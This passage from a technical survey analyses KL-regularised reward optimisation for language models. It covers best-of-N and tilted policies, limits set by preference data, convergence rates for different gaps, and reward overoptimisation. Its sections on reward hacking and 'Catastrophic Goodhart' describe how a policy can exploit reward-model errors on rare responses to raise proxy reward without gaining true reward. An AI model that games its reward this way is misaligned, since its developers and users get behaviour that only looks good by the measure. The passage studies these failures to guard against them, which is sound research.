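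For fixed p and large M, the logarithm in the formula for this design's gain is about half the one in the upper bound, so the two gains differ by a factor of about √2. The factor is larger when p is small. At M = 300,000, the upper bound is 5.16σ and the design's formula gives 3.65σ if p = 1, and the values are 4.17σ and 2.02σ if p = 0.01. Both formulas are approximate for a finite dataset. With p = 1, the design ranks 774 responses, and the best of 774 normal rewards averages 3.17σ above the mean, rather than 3.65σ.

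Some of the difference comes from choosing all the pairs in advance. If p = 1 and the labels are exact, a knockout tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses with M comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. This gain nearly matches the upper bound, but the tournament chooses later pairs using earlier results, which the model does not allow.

### From the bound to a temperature

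When K is below log(pM), the divergence is the main limit on reward, and a larger K allows more. Above log(pM), the preference data are the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend K ≈ log(pM).

To turn this budget into a temperature, suppose the learned rewards are roughly normal under the reference, with standard deviation s. Tilting at temperature β then uses a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the recommended temperature is

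β = s/√(2·log(pM)).

At M = 300,000 and p = 1, K is 12.6 and β is 0.20s. Higuchi and colleagues' admissible temperatures also fall as data accumulate, but come from a bound on the fitting error of a particular model.

Collecting more comparisons raises the data limit only slightly. With p = 1, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises it from 5.16σ to 5.29σ, or 2.6%. Doubling the 5.16σ limit would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons. With p = 0.01, doubling the dataset raises the limit by 3.9%.

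A developer cannot easily measure p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts. If p is 0.01 instead of 1, the recommended divergence at M = 300,000 falls from 12.6 to 8.0.

Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger divergence risks overoptimisation, but this does not happen in their model. The learned reward in their proof is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons, so its average under any policy equals that policy's expected true reward. A larger divergence budget can't reduce the best achievable average, so excess divergence in the model brings no benefit but does no harm. The fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed must come from proxies that do not equal the expected true reward given the comparisons.

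*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If it falls throughout, the best divergence from the reference policy is zero, regardless of the number of preference comparisons.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general statement called Goldilocks' law. The theorem starts from the best policies available without any information about the true reward or the environment. If these policies are not always equally good in the actual environment, then for any limit on the information that the learned reward carries, there is some learned reward and some temperature at which tilting improves on them. The theorem does not give the temperature or guarantee that a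 particular learned reward will help.

### Testing the square-root-logarithm law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a reference model and paired them into 300 comparisons. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and scored them with each proxy.

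For best-of-N, they recorded the highest average gold reward over the values of N they tried, up to 8,192. For exponential tilting, they weighted the same responses by exp(r̂/β) and recorded the highest average over the temperatures. In a noisy version, they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. They then fitted the peak gold reward with a constant plus a multiple of √log M, log M, √M or M. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for seven of the ten settings.

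| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
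| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the other three settings, all with exact labels, √log M gave 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy with both methods and 0.972 for the 4B proxy with best-of-N.

The results clearly favour slow, roughly logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly, and log M fits slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, so even if the data followed √log M perfectly, a log M fit at ten evenly spaced points would have an R² of 0.998. Paired tests favoured √log M over log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the 0.6B proxy.

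These fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence where it occurs, so they do not test the advice to set K near log(pM). Best-of-N with 8,192 draws reaches a divergence of only 8.0, below the 12.6 advised for the largest dataset at p = 1. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to locate each peak. A developer without a gold model could stop too early or too late and score lower than the fitted curve predicts.

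### Softer selection from a fixed pool

The procedure that approximates a tilted policy by weighting a finite pool of responses is called soft best-of-N. As β falls to zero it becomes ordinary best-of-N. For learned rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(tilted‖soft best-of-N) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β))/N.

With 8,192 responses, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only when the temperature β is above about 0.17. At β = 0.05, the bound is about 15,000, which is too large to be useful.

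Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study how soft best-of-N performs when the learned reward is wrong. They compare it with the policy that always gives a truly best response. Let C* be one over the reference probability of the truly best responses, and Ĉ the same for the responses that the reward model scores highest. With their inverse temperature converted to β, the loss of true reward is at most

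√ε_β·(√Ĉ + √C*) + R_max·√(2·log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + β·log C*,

where R_max is the largest possible reward and

ε_β = β·log E_ref[exp((r* − r̂)²/β)].

When the temperature β is high, ε_β is close to the mean squared error under the reference. As β falls, ε_β rises towards the largest squared error of any response. Lowering β therefore increases the first term of the bound but reduces the last, so an intermediate temperature can give the lowest bound.

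In the example with the overrated C, best-of-N with unlimited draws always returns C and gets a true reward of 0, while the tilted policy at β = 1 gets 0.389. The bound on the loss is 12.9 for best-of-N and 8.8 for the tilted policy. This ranks the two policies correctly, but both values are useless because the true reward never exceeds 1. The factor √Ĉ + √C* makes the bound even looser for language models, where the best responses may be extremely rare.

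Aminian and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak reward model, using a language model as the judge of true quality. With the weak one, performance declined at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. This supports choosing the temperature according to the reward model's quality. They did not vary the number of comparisons, M, so the experiment doesn't show how the temperature should depend on it.

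A trained policy can behave differently from a reweighted pool. The pool leaves out most very rare responses, so the simulation cannot show what happens if the proxy overrates one of them, whereas training could make that response common. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. A divergence budget tuned on sampled pools may therefore be wrong for training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

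### What independence rules out

The model assumes that rewards are independent, which conflicts with the experiment that supports the model. Each training response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, the winner of a single comparison would have an expected reward σ/√π, or 0.56σ, above the mean. No policy could gain more than that, however many separate pairs the developer collected. The test prompts and their responses were also new, so knowing only the training responses' rewards would have given almost no gain. The proxies improved with M because they generalised from one response to another. The √log M curve describes their results well, but the proof does not explain why it should hold for this design.

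The gold rewards were not exactly normal either. Aouad and colleagues examined four test prompts and found that the distributions had longer tails on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. They take the law's good fit as evidence that it does not depend on exact normality.

Marklund and colleagues also assume independent rewards in their main theorem, but they extend it to responses that fall into groups with equal rewards within each group. Applying the same idea here changes the data limit. Let there be H groups with independent rewards, and let p now be the probability that a prompt admits a given group. The comparisons can involve at most 2M groups, but also no more than H, so the limit becomes

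σ·√(2·log(1 + p·min{2M, H})).

Once 2M exceeds H, further comparisons do not raise it.

With other kinds of structure, the data limit can fail altogether. Suppose the reward is linear in 100 features that are independent and normally distributed under the reference. If the learned weights have a correlation ρ with the true ones, tilting with a divergence of K gains exactly ρσ√(2K). With 300,000 well-chosen comparisons, ρ would be nearly 1. At K = 50 the gain is then close to 10σ, almost twice the limit of 5.16σ for independent rewards. This gain requires the linear relationship to hold for responses far from the reference. If the reward rose with length only up to a point, the relationship would no longer be linear, and the policy could lose reward well before K reached 50.

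## Which gap is bounded, and how large the constants are

Halving a theorem's bound on the loss takes twice as much data under some of the results above, four times as much under others, and sixteen times as much under Higuchi and colleagues' analysis of weighted fitting. Much of this spread is because the theorems bound different gaps. The rest comes from the proofs and from constants that in some cases grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

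### One error, two gaps

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses with equal probability, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. If the learned reward is higher for the better response by d, the deployed policy gives that response with probability σ(d/β) = σ(2d). The target policy uses the true rewards, so d = 1 and it gives the better response 88.1% of the time.

| Learned difference d | Value gap | Regularised gap |
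|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0488 | 0.0051 |
| 0.9 | 0.0226 | 0.0012 |
| 1.1 | −0.0195 | 0.0009 |
| 1.2 | −0.0360 | 0.0034 |
| −1 | 0.7616 | 0.7616 |

Reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.1 in the first two rows roughly halves the value gap and quarters the regularised gap. The covariance and variance formulas explain why. Let e = 1 − d be the amount by which the learned reward understates the difference, and let p_t be the probability of the better response at point t on the path from the true reward to the learned one. The true reward then has covariance −e·p_t(1 − p_t) with the error, and the error has variance e²·p_t(1 − p_t), so

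value gap = (e/β)·∫ p_t(1 − p_t) dt,

regularised gap = (e²/β)·∫ t·p_t(1 − p_t) dt.

At e = 0.2 the integrals are 0.122 and 0.064, which gives 0.4 × 0.122 = 0.0488 and 0.08 × 0.064 = 0.0051. At e = 0.1 the integrals are almost the same, 0.113 and 0.058, but the factors multiplying them fall to 0.2 and 0.02.

The regularised gap is smaller than the reward gap because it includes the change in penalty. At d = 0.8 the deployed policy loses 0.0488 of reward, but it stays closer to the reference, which reduces the penalty by 0.0437. Near the target, a small change in the policy changes the reward and the penalty by almost the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel in the regularised gap.

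When the learned reward overstates the difference, the deployed policy is more concentrated on the better response than the target is, so the value gap is negative. If errors of +0.2 and −0.2 are equally likely, the value gap averages 0.0064, and with errors of ±0.1 it averages 0.0016, so the average over many unbiased fits also shrinks with the square of the error. This result is little help to a developer who fits one reward model, and it does not apply to pessimistic scores, which are deliberately too low.

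In the last row, the reward model ranks the responses the wrong way round. The deployed policy is then as far from the reference as the target is, so the penalties cancel and the gaps are equal. The choice of gap changes the rate only when the reward errors are small compared with the temperature.

### Converting one gap into the other

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). If rewards span a range B, the expected rewards of two policies differ by at most B times this distance. The divergence of the deployed policy from the target is the regularised gap divided by β, so at equal temperatures

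|value gap| ≤ B·√(regularised gap/(2β)).

For d = 0.8 and d = 0.9 this gives 0.071 and 0.034, about 1.5 times the actual value gaps. The square root turns a regularised gap that shrinks like 1/n into a value gap that shrinks like 1/√n. If 1/(βε) samples are enough for a regularised gap of ε, the conversion requires B²/(2β²ε²) samples for a value gap of ε. With B = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the number of samples rises from 200 to 20,000.

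No sharper inequality could keep the fast rate in general, because the value gap in the two-response example really is proportional to the error. However, a sharper inequality can improve the constant. A covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations, so for errors well below the temperature the value gap is at most about

(standard deviation of r* under the target)·√(2·regularised gap/β).

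This gives 0.046 at d = 0.8, close to the actual gap. When the reward depends on one direction and has an ordinary rounded peak, its standard deviation under the target is about β/√2, so the expression becomes about √(β·regularised gap). This shrinks as the temperature falls, whereas the bound from Pinsker's inequality grows.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh apply Pinsker's inequality over T rounds of learning. If the regularised gaps sum to R, the total variation distances sum to at most √(TR/(2β)). In the earlier example with confidence widths of 1/√t, the bound on R was 49 for 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1, or about 0.005 per round. The bound on the summed distances is then about 1,570, or 0.16 per round. When R grows logarithmically in T, the bound on the summed distances grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

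A bound on the value gap does not, in general, give a bound on the regularised gap. Suppose two responses are paraphrases with the same true reward, but the reward model scores one of them 2 higher. At β = 0.5, the policy gives that response 98% of the time. The value gap is still zero, but the regularised gap is 0.30.

### Where the fourth root comes from

For a fixed network, temperature and probability of failure, Higuchi and colleagues bound the sampling part of the fitting error by a multiple of T^(−1/4), where T is the number of samples used to fit the output layer. Two separate losses produce this rate.

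1. With a ridge penalty of λ‖a‖² on the output coefficients a, label noise adds about 1/(λT) to the mean squared error.
2. The developer needs a small error over the whole distribution, beyond the sample. Averages over T samples are typically off by about 1/√T, so the two errors can differ by about ‖a‖²/√T. The proof uses the ridge penalty to absorb this difference, which requires λ to be at least of order 1/√T.
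3. With λ of that size, 1/(λT) is of order 1/√T. The penalty on the coefficients of a good fit is also of order 1/√T, so the mean squared error shrinks like T^(−1/2).
4. The bridge lemma uses the root-mean-square error, which shrinks like T^(−1/4).

The ridge analysis therefore gives a rate of T^(−1/2), whereas regression with a fixed number of features usually gives 1/T. The 1/T rate is available if the weighted features vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction the network can use. Once there are enough samples to estimate that variation, λ can shrink like 1/T. Higuchi and colleagues' proof does not need such a minimum. If the minimum is tiny, the faster rate may begin only at sample sizes too large to collect in practice.

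| Mean squared error | Value gap | Data to halve it | Regularised gap | Data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/4) | 16 times | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1/T | T^(−1/2) | 4 times | 1/T | 2 times |

A sharper regression bound would thus improve the rate for the value gap to T^(−1/2), and only bounding a different gap would improve it further. The sharper bound could also reduce the number of extra samples needed at a low temperature. For label weights and a rounded peak, the effective sample size is proportional to β^1.5·T. If the mean squared error were inversely proportional to that size, halving the temperature would take about 11 times as many samples instead of 45 times, with the coverage quantity D fixed.

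The right-hand half of the table needs a stronger coverage assumption. D depends on the mean square of the density ratio between the policies on the path and the distribution used for fitting. To bound the regularised gap by the mean squared error, we need the largest ratio instead. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under a policy on the path but 0.000001 under the fitting distribution. The ratio is 1,000, yet this response alone raises that policy's contribution to D only from 1 to about 1.4. If the reward model's errors fall mainly on such responses, the variance along the path can be far larger than we would estimate from D.

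The bound is also loose in its dependence on the failure probability δ. Higuchi and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which makes the required number of samples proportional to 1/δ. Sharper concentration inequalities often replace this factor with log(1/δ), which at δ = 0.01 is 4.6 instead of 100.

### The exponential factors

If all rewards lie between 0 and B, tilting can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(B/β). Two policies tilted by different rewards can assign a response probabilities that differ by a factor of up to e^(2B/β). Both limits are nearly reached when a response is very rare and its reward differs by B from every other response's. The table shows how fast these factors grow for B = 10, alongside (B/β)², the factor that applies to some methods instead.

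| β | e^(B/β) | e^(2B/β) | (B/β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 55 | 4 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 490 million | 100 |
| 0.5 | 490 million | 2.4 × 10^17 | 400 |

For any method whose scores stay inside the confidence intervals, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh bound the total regularised gap by

(e^(B/β)/(2β))·Σ E[w_t²],

where w_t is the interval's width at the response drawn in round t, plus an allowance for intervals that miss the truth. They also show that no guarantee of sublinear growth can hold for all these methods at every temperature, because a greedy rule in the zero-temperature limit can keep choosing the wrong response.

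Suppose two equally likely responses have true rewards 10 and 5, but unlucky early scores give the better one an estimate of 0. A policy that learns only from its own responses then produces the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(5/β)), so the average wait for another score is about 4 rounds at β = 5, 149 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.5.

Wu and colleagues' bound for a fixed set of comparisons contains exp(2/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, which matches the e^(2B/β) column with B = 1. Their online bound contains exp(1/β), but that algorithm also draws one response of every pair from the reference. In the example above, it would sample the underrated response again after about two rounds at any temperature, so the bound's exponential factor overstates the delay in that case.

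Optimism removes the factor, and the bound on the total regularised gap becomes the smaller of D_w/β and √(D_w·T), up to logarithms, where D_w measures how quickly the confidence intervals narrow. With D_w = 100 and T = 10,000, the two expressions are equal at β = 0.1, and lowering β further does not increase the bound. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove the same bounds for the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(target‖deployed), which is large when the deployed policy rarely gives responses that the target often gives.

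With pessimism, the bound depends on the target's largest density ratio, C*, instead of e^(B/β). C* is at most e^(B/β), and also at most one over the reference probability of the rarest response. In the three-response example with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, C* is 18 at β = 0.25, while e^(B/β) is 2,981. As β goes to zero, C* approaches 20 and Ji and colleagues' bound switches to its slower form, which does not contain β. The bound therefore stays finite, though for a language model the best response may be so rare that the limit of C* is very large.

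Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove the 1/ε rate for a pessimistic algorithm with general classes of reward functions. Their lower bound for the KL penalty is proportional to C*, so some dependence on the target's coverage is unavoidable in the worst case.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues avoid the exponential because the first stage of their algorithm limits the density ratios to e⁴, or about 55, at any temperature. For rewards up to B, that stage needs about D_r²·(B/β)² scored responses, where D_r² is their coverage coefficient. The number of responses grows without limit as β goes to zero, but only as 1/β². With D_r² = 100, B = 10 and β = 0.5, the formula gives 40,000 responses, up to constants and logarithms.

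The same paper has an alternative theorem with a coverage assumption on policies instead of rewards. It assumes that the density ratio is at most C for every policy whose divergence from the reference is at most 2B/β, and the number of samples is then proportional to C/(βε). This is a demanding assumption because a policy with a small divergence can still have a very large density ratio. For example, moving 1% of the probability to a response with reference probability one in a billion gives a divergence of only 0.15 but a density ratio of 10 million. It is not known whether the coverage term can be additive under this assumption, as it is in the two-stage theorem.

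Higuchi and colleagues' bounds contain no explicit exponential in the temperature, but D can itself depend exponentially on the temperature if the largest reward errors do not shrink with it.

The factor e^B in Zhao, Ye and colleagues' theorem for comparisons comes from the Bradley–Terry model and does not depend on the tilt. At B = 10 it is 22,026 at every temperature, and optimism about the reward does not remove it. Chains of comparisons between closer responses might help in practice, but the worst-case bound does not include any such benefit.

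### A penalty that removes the coverage term

Coverage matters for the regularised gap because the KL penalty has too little curvature where the density ratio is high. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also study penalties of the form β·E_ref[f(π/π_ref)]. The KL divergence corresponds to f(w) = w·log w, whose second derivative, 1/w, approaches zero as w grows. If the second derivative of f is at least α > 0 everywhere, they obtain a rate of 1/(αβε), which has no coverage coefficient and does not require pessimism.

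The reason is short. With w = π/π_ref, the objective is E_ref[w·r − β·f(w)], which curves downwards by at least αβ in w. A standard fact about such objectives is that an error Δ in r costs at most

E_ref[Δ²]/(2αβ).

The average is taken under the reference policy, which also generated the data, so it needs no conversion. For a chi-squared penalty with f(w) = w²/2, α is 1. In the example with the overrated response C at β = 0.25, subtracting the best constant from Δ gives a bound of 0.38. The regularised gap with the KL penalty was 1.22, although β is not directly comparable between the two penalties.

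Huang and colleagues also used a chi-squared penalty, but their guarantee contains a coverage coefficient. The two results do not conflict. Huang and colleagues compare policies by expected reward alone, so their bound must depend on the comparator's distance from the data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues' gap includes the penalty, which already lowers the comparator's score for that distance.

Reversing the KL penalty gives another regularised gap. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate for objectives that penalise KL(π_ref‖π). The policy that maximises such an objective is proportional to π_ref(x)/(c − r(x)) for a suitable constant c, not an exponential tilt, so a small gap under that objective does not imply closeness to the target policy used here.

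### The results side by side

The table leaves out logarithms and approximation error, and n counts samples or, in online learning, rounds.

| Method | Gap | Feedback | Coverage assumption | Dependence on β | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted fit, Higuchi and colleagues | Value | Noisy scores | Path from true to learned reward | Powers of 1/β, and growth in D | n^(−1/4) |
| Pessimism, Zhu and colleagues | Reward against a comparator | Comparisons | Comparator | None | n^(−1/2) |
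| Chi-squared penalty, Huang and colleagues | Reward against a comparator | Comparisons | Comparator | Developer sets β from n | n^(−1/2) |
| Two stages, Zhao, Ye and colleagues | Regularised | Scores or comparisons | All candidate rewards | 1/β² in stage one, 1/β in stage two | 1/n |
| Pessimism, Zhao, Ji and colleagues | Regularised | Scores or comparisons | Target | 1/β | 1/n |
| Pessimism, Ji and colleagues | Regularised | Noisy scores | Target | 1/β, then none at low β | 1/n, then n^(−1/2) at low β |
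| Plain estimate, Wu and colleagues | Regularised | Comparisons | Pairs that the reference produces | exp(2/β)/β | 1/n |
| Optimism, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh | Regularised, average per round | Scores of own responses | None | 1/β, then none at low β | 1/n, then n^(−1/2) at low β |
| Strongly convex penalty, Zhao, Ji and colleagues | Regularised, with that penalty | Scores or comparisons | None | 1/β | 1/n |
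| Simulator, Liu | Regularised | Transitions | Simulator reaches every state and action | 1/β, then none at low β | 1/n, then n^(−1/2) at low β |

Every 1/n rate in the table is for a regularised gap. Older proofs gave n^(−1/2) for the regularised gap too, so part of the disagreement came from proof technique.

### Which gap suits which purpose

The regularised gap is the natural measure when the developer wants what the penalty protects, such as variety and abilities that the reward does not measure, which staying near the reference can preserve. If β reflects how much the developer values these, a policy that gives up a little reward to stay closer to the reference has lost little. The paraphrase example supports this choice, since only the regularised gap reflected that the policy had almost stopped using one of two equally good responses.

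On the other hand, users receive a model's responses, not its divergence from an earlier model. Developers often choose β by trial and error to keep training stable, and a β chosen that way doesn't reflect a judgement about how much reward to give up to reduce divergence. The regularised gap can then make a poor policy look good. In the two-response example at β = 5, the unchanged reference has a regularised gap of only 0.025, so a guarantee at that level requires no data. Its value gap is 0.050, which is the target's entire gain in reward.

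Higuchi and colleagues chose a target that keeps some variety, but their value gap does not measure whether the deployed policy keeps it too. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, a policy that always gives the better response has a value gap of −0.119, which counts as an improvement on the target, but its regularised gap is 0.063. A developer who cares about variety would need to report the divergence alongside the value gap.

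For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, both comparisons with a tilted target may be wrong, because the developer wants the most reward available and uses the penalty only as a means to that end. Liu shows that the fast rate disappears when loss is measured against the best possible reward. With a uniform reference over A responses and a single decision, the tilted policy's expected reward is within β·log A of the best possible. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε this way requires β to be about ε/log A. Substituting that into 1/(βε) gives log A/ε², which is the rate without a penalty, up to the logarithm.

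## Errors that more data do not remove

The rates in the last table are derived assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If either assumption fails, the fitted reward converges to something other than r*, and its average error levels off above zero. The loss then depends on how much true reward a policy can lose at that level of average error.

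### Small training error, large loss

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A training data distribution ν is unsafe for an error ε and a loss L if some reward function has an average absolute error of at most ε under ν, but the policy optimised for it loses at least L of true reward. Theorists call this combination of low error and high loss an error–regret mismatch.

Without a KL penalty, nearly every ν is unsafe. Suppose a response's true reward is at least L below the best, and the learned reward is too high by slightly more than 1 for this response but correct for every other response. This response then has the highest learned reward, so the optimised policy always gives it. The average error is slightly more than the response's probability under ν, so ν is unsafe if that probability is below ε. If there are more than 1/ε such responses, at least one has a probability below ε, whatever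 ν is. For ε = 0.001, a prompt with 1,001 such responses is enough to make every ν unsafe.

A KL penalty makes it harder for a reward error on a rare response to mislead the policy, but the error needed grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. Suppose a response has true reward 0 and probability 0.000001 under the reference policy ν. At β = 1, a learned reward about 17 too high makes the tilted policy give this response about 90% of the time, yet adds only 0.000017 to the average error under ν. A rarer response needs a larger error to have the same effect, but that error adds even less to the average.

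Clipping the learned reward to the range from 0 to 1 rules out errors this large. The tilt can then multiply a response's probability by at most e^(1/β), so the policy gives the bad response at most 0.0003% of the time at temperature β = 1 and 2.2% at β = 0.1. Clipping protects less at lower temperatures and against a large group of poor responses, whose total probability can be high even if each one is rare.

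This loss is part of the fitting error and enters the bridge lemma through the coverage quantity D. Once the average error has stopped falling, more samples from ν don't help, but new comparisons of the current policy's responses can, because the fit then depends on the responses that the policy gives.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on pairs of responses sampled from the policy to be optimised with others trained on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's. The model trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback's pairs correctly and 66.0% of the policy's. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's responses tended to cause overoptimisation.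 The policy's responses were sampled before optimisation began, so these figures do not show how quickly accuracy declines as the policy changes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If learned rewards have no upper limit, a policy can exploit rare responses with almost no increase in KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. For such rewards, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected learned reward and KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

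To construct the policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. These responses add at least about c to the expected learned reward. The divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log(c/(t·F(t))).

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. For F(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and a threshold t of one million, the divergence is 0.0003. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), the same construction gives a divergence of about 10.

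The true reward hardly changes, because the new policy behaves differently only about once in 100,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the new policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the divergence between the two policies goes to zero. They name the result after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

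If a learned reward is heavy-tailed, no tilted policy exists at any temperature, so the value-gap split applies only after the developer clips the reward or truncates the policy. The harm from the heavy tail then appears in the fitting error.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do much less damage. Write r̂ = r* + X, with X independent of r* under the reference. The tilt factorises:

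exp(r̂/β) = exp(r*/β)·exp(X/β).

The true reward therefore has the same distribution under the deployed policy as under the target at the same temperature, so the value gap is zero however large the errors are. The regularised gap is positive because favouring responses with high X increases divergence without increasing true reward. If X is normal with variance s², the regularised gap is s²/(2β).

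In a related result, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper bound, its average under the tilted policy grows without limit as β falls. They state this for all light-tailed errors, but their argument requires exp(X/β), where X is the error, to have a finite average. Normal errors meet this condition for every β > 0, but errors with an exponential tail do not when β is low.

Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In an example from the same paper, r* is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when r* is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error therefore averages zero at every level of true reward. At β = 0.5, the target policy has a mean true reward of 2.0, but the deployed policy has 0.49, because 99.8% of its responses come from the range where the errors occur. As the temperature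 falls, the deployed policy's mean true reward approaches 1, while the target's keeps growing.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, since the reward models Kwa's group tested looked light-tailed. When they scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 units and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

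Clipping the learned reward prevents the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, for which very large gains and losses matter. Clipping would make these indistinguishable from moderate ones. The distribution of scores still matters when rewards are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies proxies scaled between 0 and 1, where the tail describes how much of the reference policy's probability lies near the maximum score.

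Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead. They use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1))·log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α],

which for α = 2 is the logarithm of the concentrability coefficient C(π). In the example with a threshold of one million, the KL divergence is 0.0003 but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 18.4. The difference arises because the policy multiplies the probability of the extreme responses by 10¹³.

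Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the expected learned reward when the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. For α = 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler bound that needs only a finite variance:

gain in learned reward ≤ (standard deviation of r̂ under π_ref)·√(C(π) − 1).

Neither bound guarantees any gain in true reward. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the reference by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, so it is no longer an exponential tilt. Responses below the threshold get zero probability.

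To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. With the KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because all the runs used the same penalty weight and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for orders above 1.

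### When the model cannot represent the reward

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers a reward model that can come close to the true reward everywhere but cannot match it exactly. The paper assumes finitely many prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry choices, and a reward model that is linear in features φ. The policies are log-linear, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ·ψ) for features ψ and weights θ. The true reward is not linear in φ, but some linear reward differs from it by at most ε_app at every response.

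They measure the loss of true reward relative to the best possible policy. The bounds include a separate term for the effect of the KL penalty. Leaving that out, along with coverage factors and logarithms, they are:

reward model: √(d_R/n) + 2ε_app

direct preference optimisation: d_P/(βn) + min{2ε_app, β·KL(π_θ*‖π_β)}

Here d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features, π_β is the true reward's tilt, and π_θ* is the log-linear policy that maximises the regularised objective. The constant 2ε_app arises because an error of up to ε_app in each response's reward can change the difference between two policies' expected rewards by up to twice that amount. More comparisons do not reduce this constant. With direct preference optimisation, a developer can set β in proportion to 1/√n, and the whole bound then shrinks as n grows, provided its KL divergences stay bounded.

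That condition can fail because π_β becomes more concentrated as β falls. Suppose three responses have ψ = −1, 0 and 1, equal reference probabilities, and true rewards 0, 1 and 0. A log-linear policy cannot make the middle response the most likely, so the best such policy gives all three equal probability.

| β | KL(π_θ*‖π_β) | β·KL(π_θ*‖π_β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 5.57 | 0.56 |
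| 0.01 | 65.6 | 0.66 |

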